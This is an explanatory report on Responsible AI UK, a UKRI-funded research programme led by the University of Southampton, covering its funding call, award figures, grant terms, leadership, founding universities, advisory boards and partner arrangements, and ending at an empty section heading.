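# Responsible AI UK: leadership, governance and partner institutions

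## What UKRI asked for and what it pays for

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a national research programme on responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence. The University of Southampton leads it with colleagues at universities in all four nations of the UK. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding, funds the programme. RAi UK carries out research and also runs its own funding competitions, so university teams can apply to it much as they would to a research council. UKRI chose to fund RAi UK, which then chose the individual projects.

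### The funder and its vocabulary

UKRI consists of seven research councils, Research England, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. The grant terms of one council, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), govern RAi UK. Much of RAi UK's money comes from the UKRI Technology Missions Fund, which put £320 million into four technologies over the financial years 2022-23 to 2024-25. AI received £110 million of that, and one stated purpose of the AI funding was to support new approaches to responsible and trustworthy AI. As of July 2026, Kedar Pandya, the official responsible for the fund, chaired the board that oversees it.

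A research grant goes to an institution, but named academics are responsible for the research. The principal investigator leads the grant and shares this responsibility with the co-investigators. UKRI introduced new role titles for opportunities on its new Funding Service from 22 May 2023. RAi UK's founding documents use the older titles because its competition ran earlier, on the previous system.

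Full economic cost is the whole cost of a project to the university. Research Councils UK, the councils' former umbrella body, explained that it includes academic staff time, buildings (with their maintenance, utilities and depreciation) and a share of central services such as finance, personnel and the library. The councils pay 80% of it under most headings. UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*, which EPSRC applicants use, requires the organisation to agree to find the balance elsewhere. At that rate, a project with a full economic cost of £100,000 brings in £80,000 of grant, and the university covers £20,000. Funding announcements often don't specify whether the amount they give is the full economic cost or the grant.

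### The call of 2022-23

The competition opened in late 2022. In an equality assessment that November, UKRI (2022) said it grew out of the consultation for an earlier review of AI research and later discussions with grant holders, universities and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a notice for researchers, lists the call's four issuers as EPSRC, Innovate UK, the arts and humanities research council (AHRC) and the social sciences research council (ESRC). EPSRC led the call.

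UKRI explained its reasoning in the call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The three councils already funded research on trustworthy AI, but "in a piecemeal approach", and UKRI wanted one leadership team to draw the work together. The team would commission research and training, publish white papers, identify gaps, build a network across the UK and fund other researchers. Early on, it would also define "responsible and trustworthy" and establish how the meaning varies between research fields and sectors. UKRI warned that the work would take more of the investigators' time than a standard grant, partly because it expected them to join discussions with government.

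Bidders needed a team from several disciplines and more than one UK university, with links to AI research that UKRI already funded. UKRI also wanted government departments to be partners or take part in the programme's governance. It expected the winner to work closely with the Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, but kept the programme's governance separate from both. Neither institute could write letters of support for a bid.

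On management, UKRI suggested dividing the initial money into three roughly equal parts:

- the leadership and management team, with the research specified in its bid
- a flexible fund for research led by the consortium
- a flexible fund for wider participation, including small competitions open to others.

UKRI offered £25 million, so each part would come to a little over £8 million. Grants to other researchers were therefore part of the design from the start. Bidders had to explain how they would run and govern the flexible funds, and the winner had to set up a structure for making decisions about them, taking UKRI's advice on good practice. The funds had to enable new work, and the winner had to pass them on at 80% of full economic cost.

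UKRI also required an independent advisory board that would meet at least every six months and include academic, industrial and policy members from outside the organisations hosting the core leadership. UKRI would appoint its own representative to the board, and bidders did not have to name all the members in advance. Each bid had to budget for at least one post with responsibility for equality, diversity and inclusion, and show how the bidders would attract further support, in cash or in kind, from business and other partners. UKRI made that support a performance indicator but accepted that much of it would arrive only after the award.

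Judging was quicker than the usual process, in which reviewers send written reports. The councils first checked that each bid fell within the remit. An interdisciplinary expert panel then sifted the bids, though UKRI could skip this step if few arrived. Interviews with the principal investigator and up to four colleagues followed two weeks after the sift. The primary criteria were fit to the call and research quality. National importance came next, then the applicants and their partnerships, and the planning of resources and management. Candidates heard the panel's feedback during the interview and had a break to prepare further answers.

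Bids were due on 23 February 2023 and the grant had to start by 1 May, which left under ten weeks for assessment, approval and setup. The funding also depended on the Treasury and the then business department approving a business case.

### The award and its several figures

The government announced the result on 14 June 2023, six weeks after the programme's official start. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* listed the Southampton award as the largest item, at £31 million. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* gave the same figure and named Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, as leader of the consortium. Southampton's page for the grant, formally titled "AI UK", lists four strands of investment: building and managing the network, research and innovation, skills, and engagement with the public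 and policymakers.

UKRI added money in May 2024, which it announced in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. By the end of that year, *Vision to Reality* (2024), Responsible AI UK's first annual report, described the programme as a £35 million investment.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £25m | UKRI, the call | The most UKRI would pay at first, at 80% of full economic cost |
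| £31.2m | University of Cambridge, on the call | "Total budget"; matches the full economic cost of a £25m grant |
| £30m | UKRI, the call | The most UKRI would pay if it approved a further £5m; full economic cost £37.5m |
| £31m | UKRI, June 2023 | The amount "awarded"; basis not given |
| £4m | UKRI, May 2024 | Additional funding; basis not given |
| £35m | Responsible AI UK, 2024 | "UKRI investment"; basis not given |

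Dividing £25 million by 0.8 gives £31.25 million, so the £31 million is most likely the full economic cost of the grant, of which UKRI pays about £25 million and the universities about £6 million. No source confirms this, and some wording suggests otherwise. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*, for example, says the Technology Missions Fund "has invested £31 million", which sounds like cash from the funder. But a payment of that size would exceed both the £25 million limit in the call and the £30 million that UKRI mentioned as a possibility. UKRI did leave itself room to enlarge the grant later, so a £31 million payment is not impossible.

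The £35 million looks like £31 million plus the £4 million from 2024, though neither UKRI nor the programme shows this sum. If both amounts are full economic costs, UKRI contributes about £28 million. If the £4 million is all grant, UKRI contributes about £29 million, and the £35 million total adds a grant to a full economic cost. UKRI pays the full £35 million only if both amounts are cash from UKRI. The programme was still using the £35 million figure in January 2026, in *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants*. For judging public spending, it is safer to treat £35 million as the top of a range.

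It is also unclear whether the £4 million was the extra allocation UKRI had foreseen in the call. The timing fits, since the call allowed for up to £5 million of extra spending in the second year. But UKRI described the new money only as support for the programme's largest projects and some additional ones, and did not mention the earlier offer.

The sources also don't show how much of the money comes from the Technology Missions Fund. The fund's budget covered the years to 2024-25, while £15 million of the original £25 million was for the three years after that. UKRI said in the call that, because of the source of the funding, those last three years would be primarily for research within EPSRC's remit. This suggests that EPSRC's own budget pays for the later years. In 2024 UKRI did name both the fund and EPSRC as backers, but it didn't say how much each contributed.

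RAi UK reported in its first annual report that it had "deployed" over £17 million into projects, though the foreword gives the figure as over £15 million. The total probably includes commitments to multi-year projects, full economic costs, or both, because it is too high to be only grant money already spent. The call allowed £10 million for the first two years combined, and the 2024 addition would bring that to £14 million.

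### From EPSRC to the awardee

Two agreements connect the funder to a project. EPSRC makes the grant to the University of Southampton under UKRI's standard conditions, which apply between the awarding council and the research organisation receiving the money. The latest version covers existing and new grants but does not override grant-specific conditions. UKRI published nine such conditions with the 2022 call.

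Southampton then makes its own contract with each awardee. The October 2025 version of Responsible AI UK's *Terms and Conditions* describes the programme as an EPSRC-funded initiative that the University manages. EPSRC does not sign this contract, but its standard terms apply throughout, including any later amendments. The awardee must remain eligible for EPSRC funding, pass the terms on to its project partners, and do nothing that would put Southampton in breach of its own obligations.

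The awardee carries much of the financial risk. Southampton pays up to 80% of full economic cost, and under the October 2025 terms it pays on completion, once the awardee has sent an invoice and a report. Payment is due within 30 days if EPSRC's money has arrived and any checks are satisfactory. Southampton does not have to pay the awardee if EPSRC has not paid it enough. If EPSRC reclaims money because of something the awardee or a partner did, the awardee must reimburse Southampton with interest. Both EPSRC and Southampton may audit the accounts. These terms cover short projects, due to finish by 31 March 2026 unless Southampton agreed another date. Larger awards may have different payment arrangements.

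UKRI controls timing and spending most tightly. It budgeted £4 million for the first year and £6 million for the second, with no transfers between them, and £5 million for each remaining year, over which it kept some discretion. Under the conditions in the call, the grant holder must immediately report any departure of more than 5% from the year's agreed funding and get written approval for the change. UKRI expects financial returns twice a year and a progress report once a year. A UKRI project officer checks that the project keeps to its terms. If performance data arrive late or fall below an acceptable standard, UKRI can suspend the grant and withhold payment.

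UKRI also kept two opportunities to influence the programme's direction. After its first six months, the leadership team had to submit a plan for the later years, and UKRI would agree a final plan of activities at a review in year two.

Within those limits, UKRI left it to the programme to identify promising research areas, design competitions and set up the process for awarding grants. The restriction on the last three years is the most likely to affect applicants, because a project in law or the humanities may fall outside EPSRC's usual remit. UKRI said it might broaden the remit if later budgets allowed.

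### Start, end and what may follow

The programme began on 1 May 2023, as UKRI required. The call gives 31 March 2028 as the planned end date, a month short of five years. UKRI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances under the Equality Act, and made the research organisations liable for any cost overrun. In its May 2024 announcement, UKRI said the programme "will run for four years". It did not explain the difference, but may have meant the time remaining, which was almost four years.

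As of November 2026, the Responsible AI UK home page lists events up to March 2027 but does not mention a new end date or a successor programme. UKRI has published a strategy for £1.6 billion of AI funding between 2026 and 2030, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one of its six priorities, according to SMEweb's *UK Research and Innovation outlines strategy for £1.6 billion*. That makes further public money for the subject likely, but it does not commit UKRI to renewing this grant. Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025) estimates that the programme had secured at least £3 million in follow-on funding from other grants and activities.

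## Who runs the programme, and from which universities

Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton is RAi UK's chief executive officer and the principal investigator responsible for its EPSRC grant. He leads the programme with senior academics from Southampton and other universities, who hold RAi UK posts alongside their university jobs. In late 2026, RAi UK named 17 people in this leadership group, including Ramchurn.

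### The chief executive

Ramchurn comes from Mauritius and studied information systems engineering at Imperial College London. He moved to Southampton for a PhD in agent-based computing, then an emerging branch of AI, according to *Meet the Academic building trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a profile by Connected Places Catapult, a UK innovation centre for transport and cities. His later research deals with how people and machines can work together, for example to coordinate rescue teams after a disaster.

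Much of Ramchurn's work as chief executive is representing the programme. He co-wrote RAi UK's responses to government consultations on copyright and on a tool for managing AI in organisations, which it lists in its 2025 report. He also gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons systems. UKRI had asked for a principal investigator who would join this kind of discussion. Inside the programme, he sits on the committees for research, skills and public engagement.

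At the launch in June 2023, Ramchurn said in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) that AI should "not only be technically safe and accountable". For people to trust it, he said, researchers also had to understand its effects on users, their wellbeing and rights, and society at large. This broad aim helps to explain why the leadership includes a surgeon and a professor of science policy as well as computer scientists. Ramchurn also said that AI "won't threaten humanity", but he told Connected Places Catapult that the technology had given certain companies power to exploit society instead of serving it. He was later a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of advanced AI by about 100 experts, where he focused on sustainability.

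### What the earlier Hub supplied

Before RAi UK, Ramchurn directed the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which studied driverless cars, drones and other systems that act with little or no human control. UKRI put £33 million into the wider TAS programme, including £12 million for the Hub, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Southampton led the Hub, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham as partners.

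All three universities later helped found RAi UK, and several people from the Hub took roles there. Joel Fischer, the Hub's research director, became RAi UK's first research chair. Kate Devlin, who directed the Hub's advocacy and engagement, took a similar role. Angela Westley, who had managed the Hub's operations, became RAi UK's head of operations. Derek McAuley led the Nottingham side of the Hub, according to Horizon's *Nottingham experts join drive to establish Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, and later chaired special projects at RAi UK.

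In April 2023, a month before RAi UK began, the Hub also commissioned several small projects to lead into the programme's own research and help it start sooner. One team built a robot that nodded and blinked as it listened, then tested whether this made people trust it too much or share too much with it. Another examined whether the public would act on legal advice from a language model.

RAi UK also took over working methods from the Hub. It uses EPSRC's "sandpits", workshops where researchers from different universities form teams and design new projects. Its first sandpit, in June 2024, brought together 27 researchers. The Hub had also developed guidance on responsible research and innovation, the practice of anticipating a project's effects on society and responding to them during the work. One of the Hub's last projects collected that guidance for others to use.

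### Ramchurn's outside posts

Professor Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn's profile on the Responsible AI UK site lists him as co-chief executive of Empati, a start-up working on decentralised green hydrogen, and co-director of the Shell-Southampton Centre for Maritime Futures. The profile still calls him director of the TAS Hub, but his page on the AI Standards Hub site describes that post in the past tense.

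Other organisations name three more positions:

- **Sentient Sports.** In May 2024 UKRI described Ramchurn as chair of this start-up, which uses AI in sport. He co-founded or founded it along with Empati, and may have left the chair since.
- **CHAI.** Ramchurn chairs the advisory board of this healthcare AI research hub, according to CHAI's *Independent Advisory Board (IAB)*. A University of Edinburgh professor directs the hub, which is separate from the Californian centre with the same initials.
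- **Responsible AI Advisory Panel.** Ramchurn is one of 14 external members who advise ministers and officials on the government's own use of AI. The panel first met on 2 March 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*.

Two of these appointments bear on the programme's independence. Ramchurn chairs the CHAI board, whose members include a portfolio manager from his own funder, EPSRC, and a co-investigator on a project that RAi UK funds. On the government panel, he advises the department responsible for AI policy while running a programme intended to influence that policy. His seat on the panel seems to be personal rather than RAi UK's, because he appears under his own name, whereas the Local Government Association holds its seat as an organisation.

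These short biographies don't show a conflict of interest in any particular decision, but they aren't a register of interests, and they don't give start dates or say which posts are paid.

### Who holds which post

The table follows the programme's leadership page as of late 2026. Some of the page's biographical details are old. For example, it describes Tom Rodden as Nottingham's "incoming" pro-vice-chancellor for research, a post he already held according to the 2023-24 annual report.

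| Post | Holder | University |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive officer | Gopal Ramchurn | Southampton |
| Deputy chief executive | Gina Neff | Queen Mary University of London; also Cambridge |
| Chief operating officer | Matt Jones | Swansea |
| Chair, Executive Management Team | Tom Rodden | Nottingham |
| Chief of staff | Aled Lloyd Owen | Southampton |
| Chair, research | Bashar Nuseibeh | Open University |
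| Chair, skills | Muffy Calder | Glasgow |
| Deputy chair, skills | Caitlin Bentley | King's College London |
| Chair, public engagement, outreach and policy | Sana Khareghani | King's College London |
| Deputy chair, public engagement, outreach and policy | Kate Devlin | King's College London |
| Chair, equities | Elvira Perez Vallejos | Nottingham |
| Deputy chair, equities | Shoaib Ehsan | Southampton; also Essex |
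| Deputy chair, ecosystem coordination | Jack Stilgoe | University College London (UCL) |
| "Cornerstone" principal investigator | Joel Fischer | Nottingham |
| Chair, health and social care working group | Prokar Dasgupta | King's College London |
| Chair, International Ambassadors Council | Wendy Hall | Southampton |
| No titled post | Máire O'Neill | Queen's University Belfast |

Fischer's title probably refers to what RAi UK earlier called its Coordinating Keystone. This is the programme's in-house research, in which early-career researchers look for gaps between the funded projects and design new work to fill them.

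### What the Executive Management Team decides

According to Responsible AI UK's 2023-24 annual report, the Executive Management Team defines and revises the programme's strategic direction, keeps activity balanced across the pillars and tries to get the most from the available resources. The pillars, RAi UK's working divisions, write the detailed plans, carry them out, record the results and review any problems. The management team therefore decides how much effort should go into training as against research, while the skills pillar decides the content of a training scheme.

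It is less clear how Ramchurn and Rodden divide authority. Rodden chairs the body that sets strategy, but Ramchurn is chief executive and, as principal investigator, answers to EPSRC for the results.

There are five pillars:

- **Research and innovation** led the funding calls in the first year and coordinates the resulting projects.
- **Skills** supports training in responsible AI. It has also surveyed existing courses, starting from 250 resources found through web searches.
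- **Public engagement, outreach and policy** runs public events and takes research findings to policymakers.
- **Equities** oversees equality and diversity, responsible research and innovation, and research security. RAi UK also checks that its committees and funding panels include people of different backgrounds, disciplines and levels of seniority.
- **Ecosystem coordination** connects RAi UK with other national AI programmes. Stilgoe is its deputy chair, but neither the 2023-24 report nor the late-2026 leadership page names a chair.

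The pillar committees vary in size and share many members. Responsible AI UK lists Calder, Bentley, Hall and Ramchurn on the skills committee. One list of the research committee has 11 members, including Ramchurn, Jones, Lloyd Owen and Fischer. Another, on Responsible AI UK's page for Westley, adds her and gives Jones a second title, deputy chair of research. Devlin sits on the research, equities and public engagement committees. Responsible AI UK lists Rodden, but not Ramchurn, on the equities committee. The research and equities committees each have a representative of the programme's early-career researchers.

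In 2024 the programme also had four working groups, each led by a member of the leadership. Stilgoe led the group on public dialogue; Calder led the one on defence, security and the courts; Dasgupta led health and social care; and Khareghani led law and governance.

### The operations staff

Professional staff handle the daily work. The 2023-24 report lists five at Southampton, three at Nottingham and two at King's. Southampton holds the grant, and its staff cover operations, finance, communications, information systems and administration. The King's staff manage events and skills projects. At Nottingham, Lucy Veale, head of projects, oversees the funded portfolio, and Virginia Portillo coordinates work on equality and responsible innovation.

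The head of transformation, also at Nottingham, is responsible for strategy on RAi UK's outside relationships, working with the chief executive, chief operating officer and academic leaders, according to a copy of the university's job advertisement on the recruitment site Jobijoba. The job also includes long-term business planning, managing budgets and leading a team across three universities. Ben Coomber held the post in 2024, and by late 2026 Responsible AI UK listed Rose Saikayasit in the role.

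### The eight founding universities

The founders are five universities in England (Southampton, Nottingham, King's College London, UCL and Cambridge), Glasgow in Scotland, Swansea in Wales and Queen's University Belfast in Northern Ireland. All eight appear in the University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023).

The programme has leaders in all four UK nations, but Scotland (Calder), Wales (Jones) and Northern Ireland (O'Neill) have only one each of the 17. Calder and Jones hold senior posts. O'Neill, a specialist in hardware security, sits on the research committee but has no titled post. RAi UK consulted more widely when it chose its research themes in 2023, holding public meetings in Belfast, Glasgow, Cardiff and London.

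The three universities from the TAS Hub, Southampton, Nottingham and King's, form the core. They account for 11 of the 17 leaders and, in the 2023-24 report, all ten operations staff and all 15 named researchers. Eight of those researchers are at Nottingham, five at Southampton and two at King's. In *Nottingham AI researchers bag slice of £31m UKRI award*, Rodden linked the consortium to "a long history of interdisciplinary research collaboration" between Southampton and Nottingham.

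King's contributes mainly to work on skills, policy, public engagement and health. Devlin, who leads its part of the programme, works in digital humanities, and Dasgupta is a professor of surgery. UCL contributes through Stilgoe, who studies science policy and public engagement. Cambridge joined through its Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which Neff directs.

Only King's College London has given a figure for its share of the money, £5 million of the £31 million award (*King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research*, 2023). If both amounts are calculated on the same basis, King's received about 16% of the total. If RAi UK also followed UKRI's suggestion to set aside a third for wider participation, King's received about a quarter of what the consortium kept. The launch announcements from Southampton, Glasgow and Cambridge give no equivalent figures.

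By the time of the 2023-24 report, RAi UK's 23 research projects involved researchers from 28 UK universities. Most of these universities have no part in running the programme.

### Changes since 2023

The titles used at the launch suggested a more collective arrangement, with Rodden and Calder as co-chairs of a "leadership team". The University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to £31m Responsible AI consortium* (2023) also called Calder co-chair and already called Ramchurn chief executive. The University of Cambridge said Neff would direct a strategy group, and Bentley described herself as leader of the skills programme.

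By the time of its 2023-24 report, RAi UK had adopted most of its present structure. Neff was deputy chief executive, Jones was chief operating officer and Rodden alone chaired the Executive Management Team. Calder had become chair of skills, with Bentley as deputy. The management team may be the old leadership team under a new name, but RAi UK does not explain how the two are connected. Lloyd Owen had not yet joined the leaders. McAuley was one of them, but was no longer listed by late 2026.

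In July 2025, Nuseibeh, a professor of computing at the Open University who specialises in responsible software engineering, succeeded Fischer as research chair. Fischer remained in the leadership as head of in-house research. In the 2025 report, Nuseibeh said he wanted RAi UK to become the "undisputed, trusted source of expertise in responsible AI" and to do more on dependable AI engineering, deployment and sustainability.

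Nuseibeh's appointment connects the Open University to the programme's leadership but does not make it a founder, and RAi UK did not announce the university as a new institutional member. Queen Mary is connected to the leadership through Neff, who is now professor of responsible AI there. It already had a separate connection to the programme because one of its professors leads a Keystone project, one of RAi UK's largest research grants. Cambridge has kept its link because Neff still directs the Minderoo Centre there.

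The number of member universities is unclear. Nottingham's undated advertisement for a head of transformation refers to a consortium of seven institutions, not eight, but does not name them. A founder may have left, or the university may have counted differently.

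## Which boards advise the programme, and how outside bodies take part

The Industry Advisory Board and the International Ambassadors Council advise the Executive Management Team on strategy. No published document gives either group a vote on strategy or a veto over spending. Responsible AI UK describes their role as support, though its 2023-24 report called both groups "influential". EPSRC is the only outside body that clearly has the power to bind the executive, through its grant conditions.

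### The Industry Advisory Board

RAi UK asks this board to consider how relevant the programme's work is to industry, government and the public, and what effect it could have. It also asks members to help find gaps in work on responsible AI and suggest ways to fill them. The programme expects their advice to shape its research, training and links with other AI programmes, and hopes to find collaborators through their contacts.

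As of June 2026, the chair was Karen Mcluskie, deputy director for technology at the Department for Business and Trade. Mcluskie is a former diplomat who headed a UK-India technology partnership at the British High Commission in India, according to RAi UK's *Karen Mcluskie*. At that date RAi UK listed 13 other members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Farzana Dudhwala (Meta), Raymond Hounon (Google Cloud), Jason du Preez (Informatica) |
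| Defence, maritime and medical companies | Henry Tse (BAE Systems Digital Intelligence), Eshan Rajabally (BMT), Karen Kerr (Medtronic) |
| Investment and consultancy | James Wise (Balderton), Kay Firth-Butterfield (Good Tech Advisory) |
| Public bodies | Sundeep Bhandari (National Physical Laboratory), Steven Meers (Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl), Sarah Sharples (Department for Transport) |
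| Non-profit and medical centre | Rebecca Finlay (Partnership on AI), Andrew Hung (Cedars-Sinai) |

Eight of the 14 people on the board, including the chair, work for companies. RAi UK does not say who appoints them or for how long.

Members like these know how organisations build, buy and use AI. For example, Dudhwala works on safety policy and testing for the most advanced models, and Bhandari's laboratory is responsible for the UK's measurement standards. They can also put researchers in touch with likely users. In the 2023-24 report, Tse described the programme as a chance to work with academics and other industries while BAE Systems looks for ways to make its clients more productive.

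Some members work for firms whose products RAi UK's research may examine. PHAWM, one of the Keystone projects, is developing ways for people without AI expertise to audit AI systems. Its test cases include fairness in a search engine and the detection of hate speech on social media. Google and Meta have a commercial interest in those subjects, though RAi UK does not name the products under study. An adviser from either company could steer the programme away from questions that are awkward for their employer.

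There is no public sign that this has happened. Dudhwala and Bhandari both took part in a workshop that informed a 2025 RAi UK white paper. The paper's reading list covers the power of large technology companies and includes a book highly critical of Facebook and Google. The list is only weak evidence of independence, because it does the companies very little harm.

Wise, another member, chairs the government's Sovereign AI Unit, as the UK government announced in April 2026. The unit invests in British AI companies through a £500 million scheme, and Wise remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Finlay, also a member, is chief executive of the Partnership on AI, an international network of companies, charities and research bodies. RAi UK belongs to that network, as it announced in *Responsible AI UK forms global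 partnership with ‘Partnership on AI’*. The Partnership on AI's entry for the programme is dated March 2025.

Such links are normal on an industry board. A public register of interests, with a rule on when members must withdraw from a discussion, would address much of the concern, but RAi UK does not appear to have published either.

### The International Ambassadors Council

The 2023-24 report described this Council as already established, with Wendy Hall as its chair. But RAi UK did not launch it until October 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and announced it publicly on 8 December. So the Council apparently did not meet during roughly the first half of the programme, although it had a chair.

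RAi UK's *Responsible AI UK Launches International Ambassadors Council* (2025) lists six tasks. Members are to:

- build an international community around shared principles
- encourage collaboration between countries
- publicise new research and education
- advise governments and industry
- identify gaps in responsible AI and ways to fill them
- promote RAi UK's work in their own countries and organisations.

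None of these tasks involves checking the executive's decisions.

As of November 2026, RAi UK listed 11 members. Hall is chair and Sana Khareghani is deputy chair. The other nine come from universities, business, law and a research institute:

| Member | Country or region | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Walsh | Australia | AI researcher, University of New South Wales |
| Yi Zeng | China | AI researcher, Renmin University |
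| Abeba Birhane | Ireland | AI accountability researcher, Trinity College Dublin |
| Krishnan Ramayya | Educated in India and the US | Professor specialising in digital transformation |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Canada | Policy and safety lead at Mila, an AI research institute |
| Linda Bonyo | Africa | Founder of the Lawyers Hub, which works on AI policy |
| Syed Ahmed | India | Head of responsible AI at the technology company Infosys |
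| Priya Guha | UK | Investor, Merian Ventures |
| Chuen Hong Lew | Singapore | Investor, Granite Asia |

Chuen Hong Lew, who once ran Singapore's digital regulator, joined the International Ambassadors Council in 2026. RAi UK's *Responsible AI UK Welcomes Chuen Hong Lew to its International Ambassadors Council* describes this as an appointment, which suggests that the programme chooses the council's members itself. RAi UK has not published a procedure for choosing them. It planned to recruit from governments, regulators and standards bodies as well, but it does not list any of the 11 members primarily as a current official of such a body.

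Hall and Khareghani chaired the first meeting, which included people from China, Australia, the US and India. Participants wanted RAi UK to lead a network connecting research institutions and national AI safety institutes. They favoured practical guides and toolkits, joint testing and open data. They preferred to make different countries' rules work together rather than seek a single set, and wanted to look for "distinct, apolitical niches" where the Council could have a visible effect.

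The members then planned to meet in Delhi in February 2026 to continue work on a roadmap, set up a task force for future white papers and formalise their agenda. On 21 February the Council hosted an afternoon workshop for invited experts and students at the University of Southampton's Delhi campus. RAi UK's *Workshop on International Perspectives on Responsible AI* billed Hall and Ramchurn as keynote speakers, alongside Guha, Walsh, Prud'homme and Ahmed. The discussion covered equity and online safety, according to the University of Southampton Delhi. RAi UK lists a video of Ramchurn's reflections on the visit. No roadmap from the Council appears to be public.

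The Council's chair and deputy chair both belong to the programme's leadership. This makes sense if the Council's job is to promote the programme abroad. It would be a weakness if UKRI or anyone else relied on the Council for scrutiny, because Hall and Khareghani would be leading reviews of plans they had helped make.

### The early-career researchers' board

RAi UK also has a board for its early-career researchers. In an undated staff list, more recent than the 2023-24 report, RAi UK names Aislinn Bergin as chair, Liz Dowthwaite as deputy chair and Alfie Cameron as secretary, all from Nottingham. It also lists a representative for each of the three core universities: Shuang Ao for Southampton, Damian Eke for Nottingham and Deborah Olukan for King's.

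Early-career researchers also have seats on the research and equities committees. RAi UK identifies the holder of the equities seat, Olukan, as the King's representative on the board. It does not say whether the committees' early-career members can vote. All 22 researchers on the staff list work at the three core universities, so the board represents the programme's own staff and does not appear to include early-career researchers on projects RAi UK funds elsewhere.

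### How independent the advice is

RAi UK requires each Keystone project it funds to have an independent advisory board that meets at least once a year, according to its *Keystone Projects* (2023). The board must have an independent chair, at least half its members must be independent, and at least one member must come from RAi UK's leadership. This rule is a useful comparison for RAi UK's own advisory groups, though RAi UK does not say that it applies to them. The table counts people as independent if they are outside RAi UK's leadership.

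| Keystone rule | Industry Advisory Board | International Ambassadors Council |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chair | Yes | No |
| At least half independent | Yes, all 14 | Yes, 9 of 11 |
| Meets at least yearly | No meeting dates published | Launched October 2025; further meeting planned for February 2026 |

UKRI's call set a stricter standard for the programme's own board, which had to include academics from outside the host universities and a UKRI representative. The Industry Advisory Board comes closest to meeting it, but it has few academics, and one of them, Sharples, is also a professor at Nottingham. Neither group's list includes anyone from UKRI. By contrast, the healthcare AI hub CHAI has an EPSRC portfolio manager on its board. An unlisted UKRI representative may attend RAi UK's meetings, or another board may meet the requirement, but RAi UK has not explained which.

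Another body, the Strategy Group, commented on the research themes for the 2023 Keystone competition. It was probably the internal group that Neff was due to direct.

RAi UK names its advisers and outlines what it asks them to do. As of November 2026, its advisory groups' terms of reference and minutes do not appear to be public. The government's own Responsible AI Advisory Panel, on which Ramchurn sits, is more open. The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published the panel's goals, which include "constructive challenge and scrutiny". It also published a summary of the panel's June 2026 meeting within two weeks of the meeting (GDS, 2026).

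There also appears to be no published independent review of RAi UK. UKRI commissioned a review of the Alan Turing Institute, described in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which found scientific excellence but also a need for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money. The Turing naturally attracts more attention as a national institute, but UKRI planned to review RAi UK in its second year, and publishing the result would help outsiders judge the programme. For now they rely largely on RAi UK's own annual reports for 2023-24 and 2024-25.

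### Becoming an official partner

RAi UK invites businesses, funders, charities, creative organisations, industry associations and think tanks to apply to become official partners by signing up to its Partner Network. As of November 2026, RAi UK did not list partners on its network page, or say who approves them and on what terms.

When RAi UK opened the network in November 2023, it offered three tiers, called "Connect and participate", "Research Collaborations" and "Keep in Touch", according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Applications for the Responsible AI UK Network are now open* (2023). Partners would suggest case studies, exchange staff with research teams, try out early results in their own work and fund research on urgent problems in industry or government. UKRI had made outside support a performance indicator, which gave RAi UK a reason to ask for this. The current page does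 not mention the tiers, so RAi UK may have dropped them.

In return, partners receive briefings from Ramchurn and colleagues, and early access to research papers and white papers. They can propose problems for researchers to study and may be invited to working groups and meetings with government. RAi UK decides what to do with their suggestions. In March 2024, it held a partner event with discussions on finance, transport, defence, health and the creative industries, and it says it used partners' suggestions to shape its sandpit for researchers that June.

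Official partnership is separate from taking part in a funded project:

| Status | Role | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Founding university | Helped to set up the consortium | Can receive a share of the main grant |
| Grant holder | Runs a project under contract with Southampton | Receives up to 80% of full economic cost |
| Project partner | Supports a particular project | May contribute cash, staff time or other help |
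| Official partner | Advises and works with the programme through its network | Receives no grant through this status |

A company could not apply for a Keystone grant itself, but it could join a university's bid as a project partner. RAi UK expected substantial contributions from these partners but set no minimum. Its first 23 projects involved more than 150 non-academic organisations. Taking part in a project did not make an organisation an official partner of RAi UK.

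People can also take part without becoming official partners. According to RAi UK's *Join us as an official partner*, they can apply to its working groups, join the college of experts who review funding proposals, or apply to an Ecosystem Connection Group for other AI programmes, industry and government. The page seems old, because it describes the working groups as not yet formed. It also says the groups would have money to run their own calls for proposals, which would give their members more influence than ordinary partners.

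### The European partnership and the engagement counts

RAi UK also has an official partnership with the European Trustworthy AI Association, which brings together researchers, companies and people who develop technical standards. The two organisations held a workshop in London on 8 April 2025 with participants from Europe, Canada and the UK. Their joint white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drew on the discussions and found broad agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency but continuing difficulty in applying them. Compliance audits, for example, can cost more than small companies can afford. RAi UK does not describe any role for the Association in running the programme.

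In its 2025 report, RAi UK said it had "engaged" 108 universities, 236 companies, 35 government agencies and 37 non-governmental organisations. Not all of these 416 bodies are members or official partners. RAi UK does not give the period covered or define "engaged", so the total could include organisations that only attended an event. The report also gives a figure of 103 "collaboration and partnerships" from Researchfish, a system in which researchers record the results of their grants.

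## How a funding call is decided

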